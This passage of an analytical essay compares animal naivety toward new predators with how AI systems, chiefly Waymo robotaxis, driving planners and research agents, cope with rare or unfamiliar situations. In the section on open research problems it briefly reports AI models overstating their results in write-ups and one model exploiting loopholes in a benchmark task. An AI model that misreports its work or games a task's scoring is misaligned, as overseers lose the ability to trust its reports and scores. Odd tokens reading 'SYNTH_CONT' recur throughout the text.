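Animals that have lived for generations without predators give clearer examples of naivety. Charles Darwin described "very silly birds" on an island where people had never lived, and hunters could walk up to them. Wallach and colleagues list more recent cases. Tammar wallabies in Australia change how much they watch for danger depending on the size of their group, but those in New Zealand, which have had no predators for 130 years, do not. Northern quolls responded less to the scent of dingoes and cats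 after only 13 years on an island without them.

These losses need not be genetic. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues note in *Relaxed selection in the wild* that moose growing up without wolves are less vigilant, but mothers quickly become more vigilant after losing calves to returning wolves. These moose had kept the ability to be wary but lacked the experience that triggers it.

Animals can respond usefully to a new enemy if their population has lived with a related one. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes skinks, a kind of lizard, that avoided newly introduced black rats on an island where another species of rat had lived for about 3,000 years. The black rats were familiar to the skinks as rats, much as the goat was familiar to the delivery robot as an obstacle that might move.

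Comparisons between places can't easily isolate the effect of exposure to predators, because islands also differ from the mainland in food, crowding and the animals that founded their populations. For example, *Antipredator behavior of European rabbits by day and night* (2026) compared rabbits that lived with foxes and cats, with cats only, and with neither. Every site with neither predator was an island or a fenced area, and no site had foxes without cats.

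It can also be hard to tell whether animals avoid a predator because it is dangerous or because it is familiar. Australian bandicoots avoid gardens with dogs but not gardens with cats. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* attributes this to the bandicoots' long history with dingoes, which are closely related to dogs. According to Wallach and colleagues, the researchers who made this observation acknowledge that the difference could also reflect how dangerous each predator is to bandicoots.

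The populations that coped worst may no longer exist. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) compares pairs of related Australian mammals. Both species in each pair disappeared from the mainland, where cats and foxes had spread everywhere. The burrowing bettong, a rabbit-sized relative of the kangaroo, survived on islands without these predators, while the desert bettong had no island population and is extinct. Three other pairs show the same pattern. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, dispute the general claim that these predators cause extinctions. They found that for 43.6% of the populations concerned, records did not confirm that the animals vanished after foxes arrived. For cats, the figure was 19.6%.

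The island pattern is good evidence that the predators mattered, but it doesn't show whether the prey's naivety was the reason. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* names a second likely cause: introduced predators often become very numerous. Even prey that recognized these predators perfectly might die out if they met them often enough.

### Strange eggs in the nest

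The village weaverbird of Africa has an unusually good defence against cuckoo eggs. Each female lays eggs that closely match one another but differ from those of other females, so a cuckoo's egg tends to stand out.

People took weaverbirds to islands without the cuckoos that lay eggs in their nests, and the island birds became worse at rejecting foreign eggs. Lahti and colleagues explain that the birds' ability to tell eggs apart remained intact. Each female's eggs had become less like one another and less distinct from other females' eggs, so a foreign egg was harder to pick out. An experimenter who counted only rejected eggs might have mistaken this lack of information for a loss of the ability to recognize foreign eggs.

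Hosts can also change their behaviour where cuckoos become rare but don't disappear. In 1998 Michael Brooke, Nicholas Davies and David Noble reported that reed warblers at an English fen rejected fewer model cuckoo eggs as cuckoos became scarcer over about 12 years. Rejection declined too fast for genetic change to explain, so the warblers were probably adjusting to the risk. As with cuckoo chicks, a host that rejects strange eggs may reject its own by mistake, so accepting them may be the better choice when cuckoos seldom visit, even if a warbler occasionally raises a cuckoo as a result.

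### Bettongs among a few cats

Experiments that change animals' exposure to predators avoid many of the problems of comparing populations. The burrowing bettong suits such experiments because the animals available for release came from islands that had been largely free of mammalian predators for more than 7,000 years.

In October 2014, West and colleagues moved 352 bettongs into a fenced area of 26 square kilometres in South Australia that contained one feral cat. They added five more cats the following year, all of them sterilized. As a control, they moved ten bettongs to an area without cats. They fitted radio collars to 23 of the cat-exposed bettongs and all ten controls, and measured how close a person could walk to each collared animal before it fled.

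After 18 months, the cat-exposed bettongs fled from farther away than the controls and approached food more slowly. The researchers compared each collared animal's flight distance with its own distance before the move, so the change happened within individual lifetimes, and learning explains it better than natural selection does. Moseby et al. (2018) found no physical or behavioural trait that predicted which bettongs survived, and suggest that there were too few cats to cause strong selection in so short a time. Cat-exposed males had longer hind feet than males in their source population, which may have resulted from selection or from growing up in different conditions.

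The control group was small, and each treatment had only one enclosure, so some other difference between the two areas could have affected the animals. Moseby et al. (2024) reduced this problem by putting bettongs from a predator-free population in the same paddock as bettongs from a population that had lived with cats for up to six years. Some differences in behaviour between the two groups lasted for months.

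The best evidence that greater wariness helps animals survive comes from bilbies (long-eared marsupials) that lived with cats in the same reserve. *Cat exposure makes bilbies smart!*, from Arid Recovery, which runs the reserve, reports that researchers released 21 bilbies with two years' experience of cats and 21 without it into an area with ten cats. The experienced bilbies survived better over the next 40 days. If experience had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 24 such trials (p = 0.042).

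Experience of one predator may not protect an animal from another. Arid Recovery's *Prey Naivety* describes an earlier trial that moved 66 bettongs to an area with cats in 2008. The population had survived for three years when a single fox got through the fence, and by March 2013 the bettongs there had died out. This may have happened because foxes were unfamiliar to them, or because the fox was too good a hunter for any bettong.

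Exposure to a safer, native predator has had mixed results. Stepkovich et al. (2024) found that bettongs living with western quolls fed more attentively but did not show that they could tell predators from harmless things. Researchers have since released bettongs into a large area of Sturt National Park. UNSW's *Back from the brink* reports that the researchers hope the animals will learn to live with cats and foxes.

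### Defences that outlast their enemies

Some animals respond correctly to a danger that many generations of their ancestors never met. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They still recognize a rattlesnake as a predator and throw sand at it, although they have lost nearly all their resistance to its venom. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about 3 million years, neither recognize rattlesnakes as predators nor resist their venom.

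Slow decay could explain part of this. Suppose that a squirrel generation lasts a year and that mutation breaks one gene copy in 100,000 per generation. If no selection acted on a gene, the average share of working copies after 70,000 years would be

(1 − 0.00001)^70,000 ≈ 0.50

After 3 million years without selection, practically none of these genes would still work. A defence that needed a single gene might last 70,000 years without selection, but if it needed ten such genes, all ten would still work in only about one case in 1,000. Recognizing a snake and responding to it probably depends on many genes, so selection for some other purpose has probably maintained most of them.

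Lahti and colleagues suggest several ways a defence can persist after the predator it evolved against disappears. The defence may also work against predators that remain. Brain circuits for noticing snakes may also help an animal find food or mates, so selection for those abilities would maintain the circuits. The researchers call this "buttressing pleiotropy" but note that nobody has demonstrated it directly in a natural population. Wang and DuBose found the same protection in their model of traits shared between common and rare conditions.

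A defence is also more likely to persist if it takes few resources to maintain. A squirrel that never meets a snake uses no energy fighting one, so there is little selection against the behaviour. Venom resistance, however, may take substantial resources to maintain even where there are no snakes. Defences that require many resources can disappear quickly. After a clean-up removed cadmium from their habitat, a population of worms lost much of its cadmium resistance within 9 to 18 generations, though worms arriving from unpolluted places probably sped up the change.

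Bettongs have kept some old defences and lost others. Arid Recovery reports that bettongs with no experience of dogs, dingoes or foxes responded better to a model of a dog or dingo than to a model of a fox. Their distant ancestors had lived with dingoes and similar-looking predators but never with foxes. Rabbits, whose ancestors had a longer history with foxes, responded better to the fox model, so the dog model was not simply the more frightening of the two. But the same inexperienced bettongs ignored the scent of the Tasmanian devil, another predator from their species' past. Bettongs that had lived with cats approached devil scent cautiously, although they had never met a devil either, so experience with one predator had apparently made them warier of the smell of another.

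### The first shortage of salt

An animal can also respond well to a need it has never had before. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but a rat that is short of sodium seeks out salt and drinks salty water eagerly, even if this is the first shortage of its life.

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge repeatedly showed laboratory rats a metal lever and then squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. The rats soon shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to induce a sodium shortage in the rats. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. Every earlier encounter with the lever had been unpleasant, so ordinary learning from reward could not have produced this behaviour.

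The shortage was new to these rats, but their ancestors had probably run short of sodium many times, because plants usually contain little of it. Selection therefore had many chances to shape a response. The response is also very general: a shortage attracts a rat to whatever it has learned to associate with the taste of salt, even a metal lever that none of its ancestors saw. The rat does not need a separate inherited reaction to each source of salt.

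## AI systems at work in unusual and unfamiliar situations

Companies that run AI systems could know how often an agent had faced a type of situation before failing in it, but they rarely publish such figures. Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence because US rules require companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Many recent reports come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

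### A city without traffic lights

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service.

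A small increase in requests for help can cause long waits, even if each car drives as well as before. Suppose the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. They keep up at 90 a minute, but at 120 the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a car that asks for help has 600 others ahead of it and waits six minutes.

Waymo had foreseen that traffic signals could lose power, and it says its method for handling them worked in smaller outages. This outage differed in how many cars needed help at once, much as a flood that reaches every nest differs from one that reaches a few. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. A test of one car at one dark junction would have missed both problems. Waymo's account gives the number of signals its cars crossed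 but not how many cars got stuck.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children and stay stopped until its red lights go off. Waymo's cars had software for this, and also a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, reports that the two conflicted after a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

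The cars failed because two rules conflicted, each of them sensible in its usual context. They had stopped for school buses before the update, so they had been prepared for the situation and it was not too rare for them to handle. Rarity may still help explain why Waymo did not catch the problem before releasing the software.

Waymo updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, then recalled 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and, according to a message from NHTSA to Waymo, asked the company to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter about software updates. Some of the cars involved in those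 five may not yet have had the fix.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

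In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The fix evidently did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The first known incident happened only eight weeks before the update was finished, and the new inquiry opened about 50 weeks after. If the agency's count covers that whole period, most incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total count is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

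### Floods and closed lanes

Two more recalls followed in 2026. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood.

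The other recall followed at least 13 cases in which cars entered closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one in Phoenix on April 11, five more there on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The Phoenix cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The Bay Area cars drove between the cones, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the roadworks, or both. The clusters show that cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, which is less of a risk with human drivers.

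| Situation | Status before the failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citywide power cut | Single dark signals foreseen; the number at once was new | Cars overloaded the remote staff with requests |
| Stopped school bus | Foreseen | One rule overrode another; in January, a remote worker made a mistake |
| Flooded fast road | Cars could detect the water; frequency in training unknown | The car slowed but did not stop |
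| Closed freeway lanes | Frequency in training unknown | Cars missed the closure or put other hazards first |

None of these situations was clearly absent from training. But recalls are a biased sample of failures because they concern faults that a whole fleet shares. A single car's failure to respond correctly to a goat would seldom lead to a recall. School buses also get unusual scrutiny. The bus in the January case, for example, carried cameras that film passing vehicles.

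The reports also leave out nearly all the uneventful encounters. Twelve citations in 200 encounters with stopped school buses would imply a much higher failure rate than twelve in 200,000, but Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. The company says it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but it doesn't include those figures either. Without these figures and the training data, outsiders can describe how a car failed but can't calculate how its failure rate depends on how common a situation is.

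### The curse of rarity

Some researchers put much more weight on rarity. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle to safe self-driving cars is that dangerous situations are extremely rare and depend on so many variables. Part of the problem is that rare cases contribute only a small share of the gradient, as learning theory predicts. Liu and Feng identify noise as another part.

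A training program estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of n examples:

estimate from all data = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the gradient from example i. Suppose that a fraction p of the examples are dangerous situations, and that ordinary driving has nothing left to teach, so its gradients average zero. They still push the parameters in random directions, and in any one batch these pushes do not cancel exactly. A second estimate sets the ordinary examples to zero and keeps the rest. It has the same average as the first, but if gradients are typically as large in ordinary situations as in dangerous ones,

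variance with all data ≥ (1/p) × variance with dangerous situations only

If one example in a million is dangerous, including the ordinary ones makes the variance at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The theorem suggests that developers should train only on dangerous situations, provided they can identify them. These must include near misses, because a car trained only on crashes never learns how to avoid them. The assumption that ordinary driving contributes nothing to training suits the task Liu and Feng had studied, training simulated traffic to provoke accidents, but it is less safe for a car that must also keep its ordinary skills. When common and rare situations call for different responses, as with Waymo's two rules about buses, the ordinary examples contribute more than noise, and leaving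 them out changes what the car learns.

Safer self-driving cars are harder to improve because they meet fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, put the rate of fatal events for human drivers at about one in 100 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. At that rate, human drivers would have about two fatal events over the same distance.

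The earlier version also mentions the diagnosis of rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the model has learned the disease well. Suppose a model detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of people who do not have the disease. If one patient in ten has the disease, 92% of the model's positive results are correct. If one patient in 10,000 has it, only about 1% of them are correct. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, so a high share of false alarms for a rare disease is not evidence that training neglected it. A better test would be to compare the share of actual cases the model detects for common and rare diseases that are equally hard to recognize.

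Liu and Feng propose three remedies: collecting more data on rare events, building models that generalize and reason better, and reducing the number of dangerous situations. Waymo's flood restrictions are an example of the last remedy. Most of the measured results concern data on rare events.

### Manufacturing rare events

Developers can't stage thousands of real near-collisions, so they simulate them, and an early use of these simulations was safety testing. University of Michigan (2023) describes virtual vehicles that learned from data on rare events to drive dangerously around a self-driving car, which made the tests thousands of times faster.

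Waymo (2026) has since announced a system that generates the camera and laser-sensor data its cars would record in almost any scene, including a tornado, a meeting with an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. About two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into flood water on a much faster road. Waymo does not say whether its cars trained on such scenes, and it gives no measurement of whether the system makes them safer.

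Academic groups have measured the benefit for planners, models that turn camera images into a path for the car. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt recordings of ordinary drives as editable three-dimensional scenes. Their program picked a vehicle in each scene, put it on a collision course with the car and calculated how the car could avoid it. They trained two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 real ones, and tested them in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts other vehicles in the car's way. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% of runs to 28.2%, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

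SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of possible paths, and the researchers had added evasive ones to its list. Adding these paths without the training raised collisions to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. The researchers did not compare SparseDrive with a planner that received the same extra training on real scenes alone. They also reported results from the point in training when SparseDrive performed best in simulated driving, which may overstate the improvement. On ordinary recorded drives, its planned paths ended up farther from the human driver's path.

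*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planner called DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9% of its collisions. Missing information therefore explains few of these failures. The planner responded poorly to vehicles it had detected, which is what too little practice would produce, since dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

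The researchers copied the part of each planner that chooses a path and searched for movements by another vehicle that would make this copy crash. They rejected any scene with no possible escape, turned 50 of the others into realistic video and trained the planner on the escapes. To separate the effect of these scenes from that of extra training, they gave other copies 50 scenes of different kinds.

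| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Car recovers from its own errors, no threat | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Threats aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Threats aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The sets were all the same size, so the share of rare scenes in training can't explain the differences between them. Those differences depended on whether the scenes exposed the particular planner's weaknesses and on the quality of the escapes it learned from. When the researchers kept the scripted threats but gave DiffusionDrive better escapes to learn from, its collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Training on the targeted scenes barely changed the collision rate on ordinary drives.

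SparseDrive's starting collision rate was 52.7% in one study and 28.0% in the other, although both used NeuroNCAP, so the numbers are comparable only within each study. All of these collisions were simulated. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that programs that search for dangerous scenes may produce physically or behaviourally implausible ones, and that improvement on them may not reduce risk on real roads.

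### Problems that nobody had solved

An open research problem is more strictly unfamiliar than a flooded road, because training data cannot contain a solution nobody has found. Even so, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics in 2026.

AI models did much worse in a test of machine-learning research described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The research group Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

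One possible reason for the contrast is that a program can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can make many attempts and discard the faulty ones until a proof passes. In machine-learning research, an experiment can show that one idea beats another but not that a much better idea exists. Other results fit this explanation. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tests models on a narrow task with a clear score, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. As the title indicates, Fable set a new best result, but it also exploited loopholes in the task more than the other models. By contrast, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges that required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

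However, these tasks differ in many other ways, and Epoch AI's models could also measure how well each idea worked. None of these studies gave models the same problem with and without a reliable check, so the explanation remains untested.

Dense coverage of the surrounding field in the training data may also help. Mathematicians have published many methods and partial results, and a new proof may combine them in a way nobody has tried, much as a robot might combine what it knows about snow and traffic officers. In a related result from Epoch AI, two newer models that already knew of the human training method did better than the first two, but still did not fully solve the task. Knowing the method probably helped, but the newer models may also have been more capable in general. A direct test would be to remove the surrounding literature from a model's training data, as researchers removed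 strong cyclones from a weather model's.

Selective reporting alone could explain part of the contrast. A company that tries its system on 100 open problems and solves three will announce the three, but Epoch AI's early results concern a single problem that it chose in advance. This explanation is hard to test because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts on open problems have failed. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes another project that published its failures. CRUX, at Princeton, had AI agents write research papers, which human authors judged and rejected.

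A low score on unfamiliar problems can also come from how researchers run the test. ARC is a set of puzzles meant to be new to the AI models that attempt them. The official testing program deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, its score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The puzzles were just as unfamiliar in both tests, so much of the model's apparent failure to cope with novelty came from losing access to its earlier work.

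## Whether evolution prepares agents for the unforeseen better than training does

Some species thrive on continents where none of their ancestors lived, while a self-driving car may need new training before it can cross a border. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that natural selection produces agents that can handle situations nobody foresaw, and that machine learning largely ignores such situations. Their argument has four premises:

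1. The world keeps producing situations to which nobody could have assigned a probability.
2. The formal framework of reinforcement learning leaves such situations out.
3. Evolution nevertheless produces organisms that cope with conditions far from their past.
4. They cope because life keeps branching into diverse lineages, and unforeseen events keep eliminating the fragile ones.

They conclude that the framework may be one reason AI systems remain fragile, and that researchers should try to build a similar process into training.

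### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A bet on a die involves risk, while Knightian uncertainty covers events like the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have estimated the probability of that invention beforehand, because describing the wheel well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

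Another economist, Milton Friedman, rejected the distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. But the argument here depends only on the weaker claim that developers can't list everything an agent will encounter, which few developers would dispute.

An agent can still prepare for events that nobody listed. An aircraft with spare fuel, for example, copes better with many kinds of surprise. Lehman and colleagues also imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. A neural network may classify a new species as safe if its measurements fall among those of edible ones, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone because it is new.

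### What the mathematics leaves out

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the rules of the environment never change. The agent's usual objective is to maximize

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one, so a disaster that far ahead hardly affects what the agent learns. Most training also divides experience into separate episodes. A robot can wear out its motors to finish slightly sooner, because the damage never carries over into the next episode. Training also scores one agent at a time, but a company may deploy thousands of copies that all fail in the same weather.

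Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. In meta-learning, for example, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. Lehman and colleagues reply that if the new tasks come from the same range as the training tasks, the agent only has to work out which familiar kind of task it faces.

However, the mathematics can accommodate Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that considers a set of possible probabilities and chooses the action with the best worst case. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out change at every step in an unknown way, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent picks the second, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance, and doesn't switch even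 if the first has been paying out more often, since an adversary might be luring it into switching. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) develops a related approach in control theory, in which the best amount of exploration depends on the level of uncertainty.

The second premise is therefore too strong as a claim about what the mathematics can express. But someone still has to supply the ranges, and if the second machine's chance could really fall to 0.1, the agent's guarantee would not hold.

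Evolution also has some of the same shortcomings. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out that standard evolutionary theory, like machine learning, treats adaptation as the optimization of an averaged final score. Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution has no fixed time horizon, because a lineage can die out after any period of success. But the threat of extinction did not prepare the simulated birds that evolved to nest low in dry years and died out in the next floods.

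### What past extinctions show

Palaeontologists usually estimate that more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. The species alive today are a selected sample, so they can look robust through luck alone. Suppose that 1,024 lineages go through ten catastrophes, and each lineage has a 50% chance of surviving each catastrophe. On average, one lineage will survive all ten, but its chance of surviving an eleventh is still 50%. Extinctions leave more robust lineages only if lineages differ in some quality that helps them survive one catastrophe after another.

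Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested for such a quality in a large catalogue of marine fossils. Older genera (groups of related species) were more likely to survive an extinction event than younger ones. In the researchers' model, each genus has a fixed toughness, and in each event

effective toughness = toughness × luck

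The model removes the genera with the lowest effective toughness, matching the number of extinctions in the fossil record. Without the luck factor, it explained 25% of the variation in survival across 84 events and overestimated how well old genera survived. With luck included, it explained 64%, and 57% of its extinctions were due to bad luck, meaning the genera were tough enough to have survived without it.

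The researchers then let every genus in the model grow tougher or weaker with age. This barely improved the fit, and the best rate of change was close to zero. The fossils support part of the fourth premise, that events filter out fragile lineages, but they provide no evidence that surviving makes a lineage tougher. The model also fits well while giving new genera the same range of toughness in every period, with no accumulated robustness passed on to them, though a good fit doesn't rule out such gains.

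Resilience to one kind of extinction event may not help in another. Two events, about 282 and 245 million years ago, eliminated only 12% and 14% of genera but an unusually large number of very old ones. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that surviving these events required a different kind of resilience from surviving most others.

Lehman and colleagues rely on the Lindy effect, the idea that something which has lasted a long time will probably last longer still. The fossil evidence for it is mixed. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a "law of constant extinction", which *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains as the claim that a lineage's risk of dying out doesn't depend on its age. Johnson (2025) notes in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* that it is unclear whether young species generally die out faster.

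In some crises, older lineages were more likely to die out. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* finds this pattern among insects in the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, but no effect of age in stable periods. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that older dinosaur species were more likely to go extinct during the group's last ten million years, but not earlier. Long success under one set of conditions may have left these lineages specialized for those conditions.

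### Species that invade

Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s, carried in ships' ballast water. They spread fast and displaced native species. Lehman and colleagues present the mussels' success as generalization that engineers can't match. But the native species were also products of evolution, and it had not prepared them for the arrival of zebra mussels.

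Successful invaders are also a selected sample. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Only about 5% had been introduced to the other continent. About half of those established themselves, and about half of the established species spread. Roughly one native species in 80 therefore became an invader, but nobody knows how the 95% that were never introduced would have fared.

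A success rate of one half is still high, and well above the older "tens rule", which holds that a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and a tenth of those become invasive. For plants and invertebrates, *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* cites a proposed figure of 25%. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that most failed introductions leave no record, so all these rates may be too high.

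Counting species also hides failures. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, analysed 832 introductions of birds. Of the 227 that involved two to ten birds, 28% succeeded. If people try twice with the same species, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is already

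1 − 0.72² ≈ 48%

Introductions with more founders succeeded more often. Small populations can die out by chance even in a suitable environment, so a failed introduction is weak evidence that the species could not cope with the new environment. But Blackburn and colleagues add that even large numbers of founders can't make up for an unsuitable environment.

A new environment is often more familiar than it seems. *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history* (Rönnfeldt, Holle and colleagues, 2026) compared the climates that 316 plant species occupy at home and abroad, across 1,566 introductions. In the median case, only 0.78% of the range of climates was new to the species. A few species expanded much further, some by more than 50%. The comparison covered only climates available in both places, so it provides little evidence about climates that are entirely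 new to a species. Climate is also only one part of an environment, and the plants may have met unfamiliar competitors and diseases. Still, most of these plants are more like an agent that meets familiar conditions in a new place than one that meets something it has never encountered.

Success also means something different for a mussel population than for a car. Suppose that a female mussel lays 500,000 eggs in her life. The population grows if just three of them survive to breed, so the species can spread through the new lake even if nearly every individual dies before breeding. A company could not run a car service if nearly all of its cars failed.

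### Driving on the other side of the road

Lehman and colleagues also give the example of people who learned to drive in the United States and then drive in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. They doubted that an AI model trained only on American roads could do this without further training.

These drivers have a lot of help that natural selection did not provide. They know about the change before they arrive, can read the road signs, and have years of practice with cars that other people designed for human use. Evolution produced the brain that learns all this, but their ancestors were never selected for driving on the correct side of the road. The drivers' success shows at most that evolution can produce very general learners, not that repeated filtering by unforeseen events made them general.

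The British company Wayve has provided a partial test in the opposite direction. UKTN (2025) reports that, after 500 hours of American driving data, Wayve's system did about as well in the United States as in Britain. Autonomous Vehicle International reports more cautiously that its performance approached the British standard, and says that the company collected the data over eight weeks. Someone who drives an hour a day would need about 16 months to drive that much, so the system adapted, but more slowly than a tourist does.

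Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) then described a single model that drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities. But its fleets had collected training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the training covered driving on both sides of the road. People supervised the drives, and Wayve doesn't say how often they had to take over. By 2026, according to an announcement published by the investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the total had passed 500 cities, with training data from more than 70 countries. Broad training evidently makes driving in a new city much easier. Whether a model trained on only one side of the road could drive on the other remains untested.

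Large language models raise the same difficulty for the argument, which is mainly about agents trained by reinforcement learning in narrow environments. Lehman and colleagues accept that these models are useful in many situations their developers never planned for, and attribute this to extremely broad training data. They wrote in January 2025. AI systems have since proved major open results in mathematics, so training can evidently prepare models for some problems that nobody had solved.

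### Natural selection and training compared

| | Natural selection | Machine training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Surviving offspring | A reward or measure of error that developers choose |
| Frequency of feedback | About once per lifetime | After every batch or episode, often millions of times |
| What passes on | Genes, and in some species what the young learn from others | All the weights, including everything the agent has learned |
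| Effect of a fatal mistake | The animal dies, and its relatives learn nothing from it unless they saw it | The program adjusts the weights and training continues |
| Source of the situations | The surroundings, including other evolving organisms | Developers, their data and their simulators |

Most evolutionary algorithms belong largely in the right-hand column. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms usually search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and that their populations soon become uniform. The evolved network's failure to catch the faster of two falling objects is not evidence against the mechanism Lehman and colleagues propose, because all the network's trials were versions of one fixed task.

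Some conclusions apply to both processes. Neither can adjust an agent directly to a situation that never affected its score, so success there has to come from features the situation shares with familiar ones, or from a general ability such as caution or learning. In both, a situation that contributes little to the score has little influence. And in both, diversity protects the group more than its members. If each of N different lineages has an independent chance q of surviving a catastrophe, the chance that at least one survives is

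1 − (1 − q)^N

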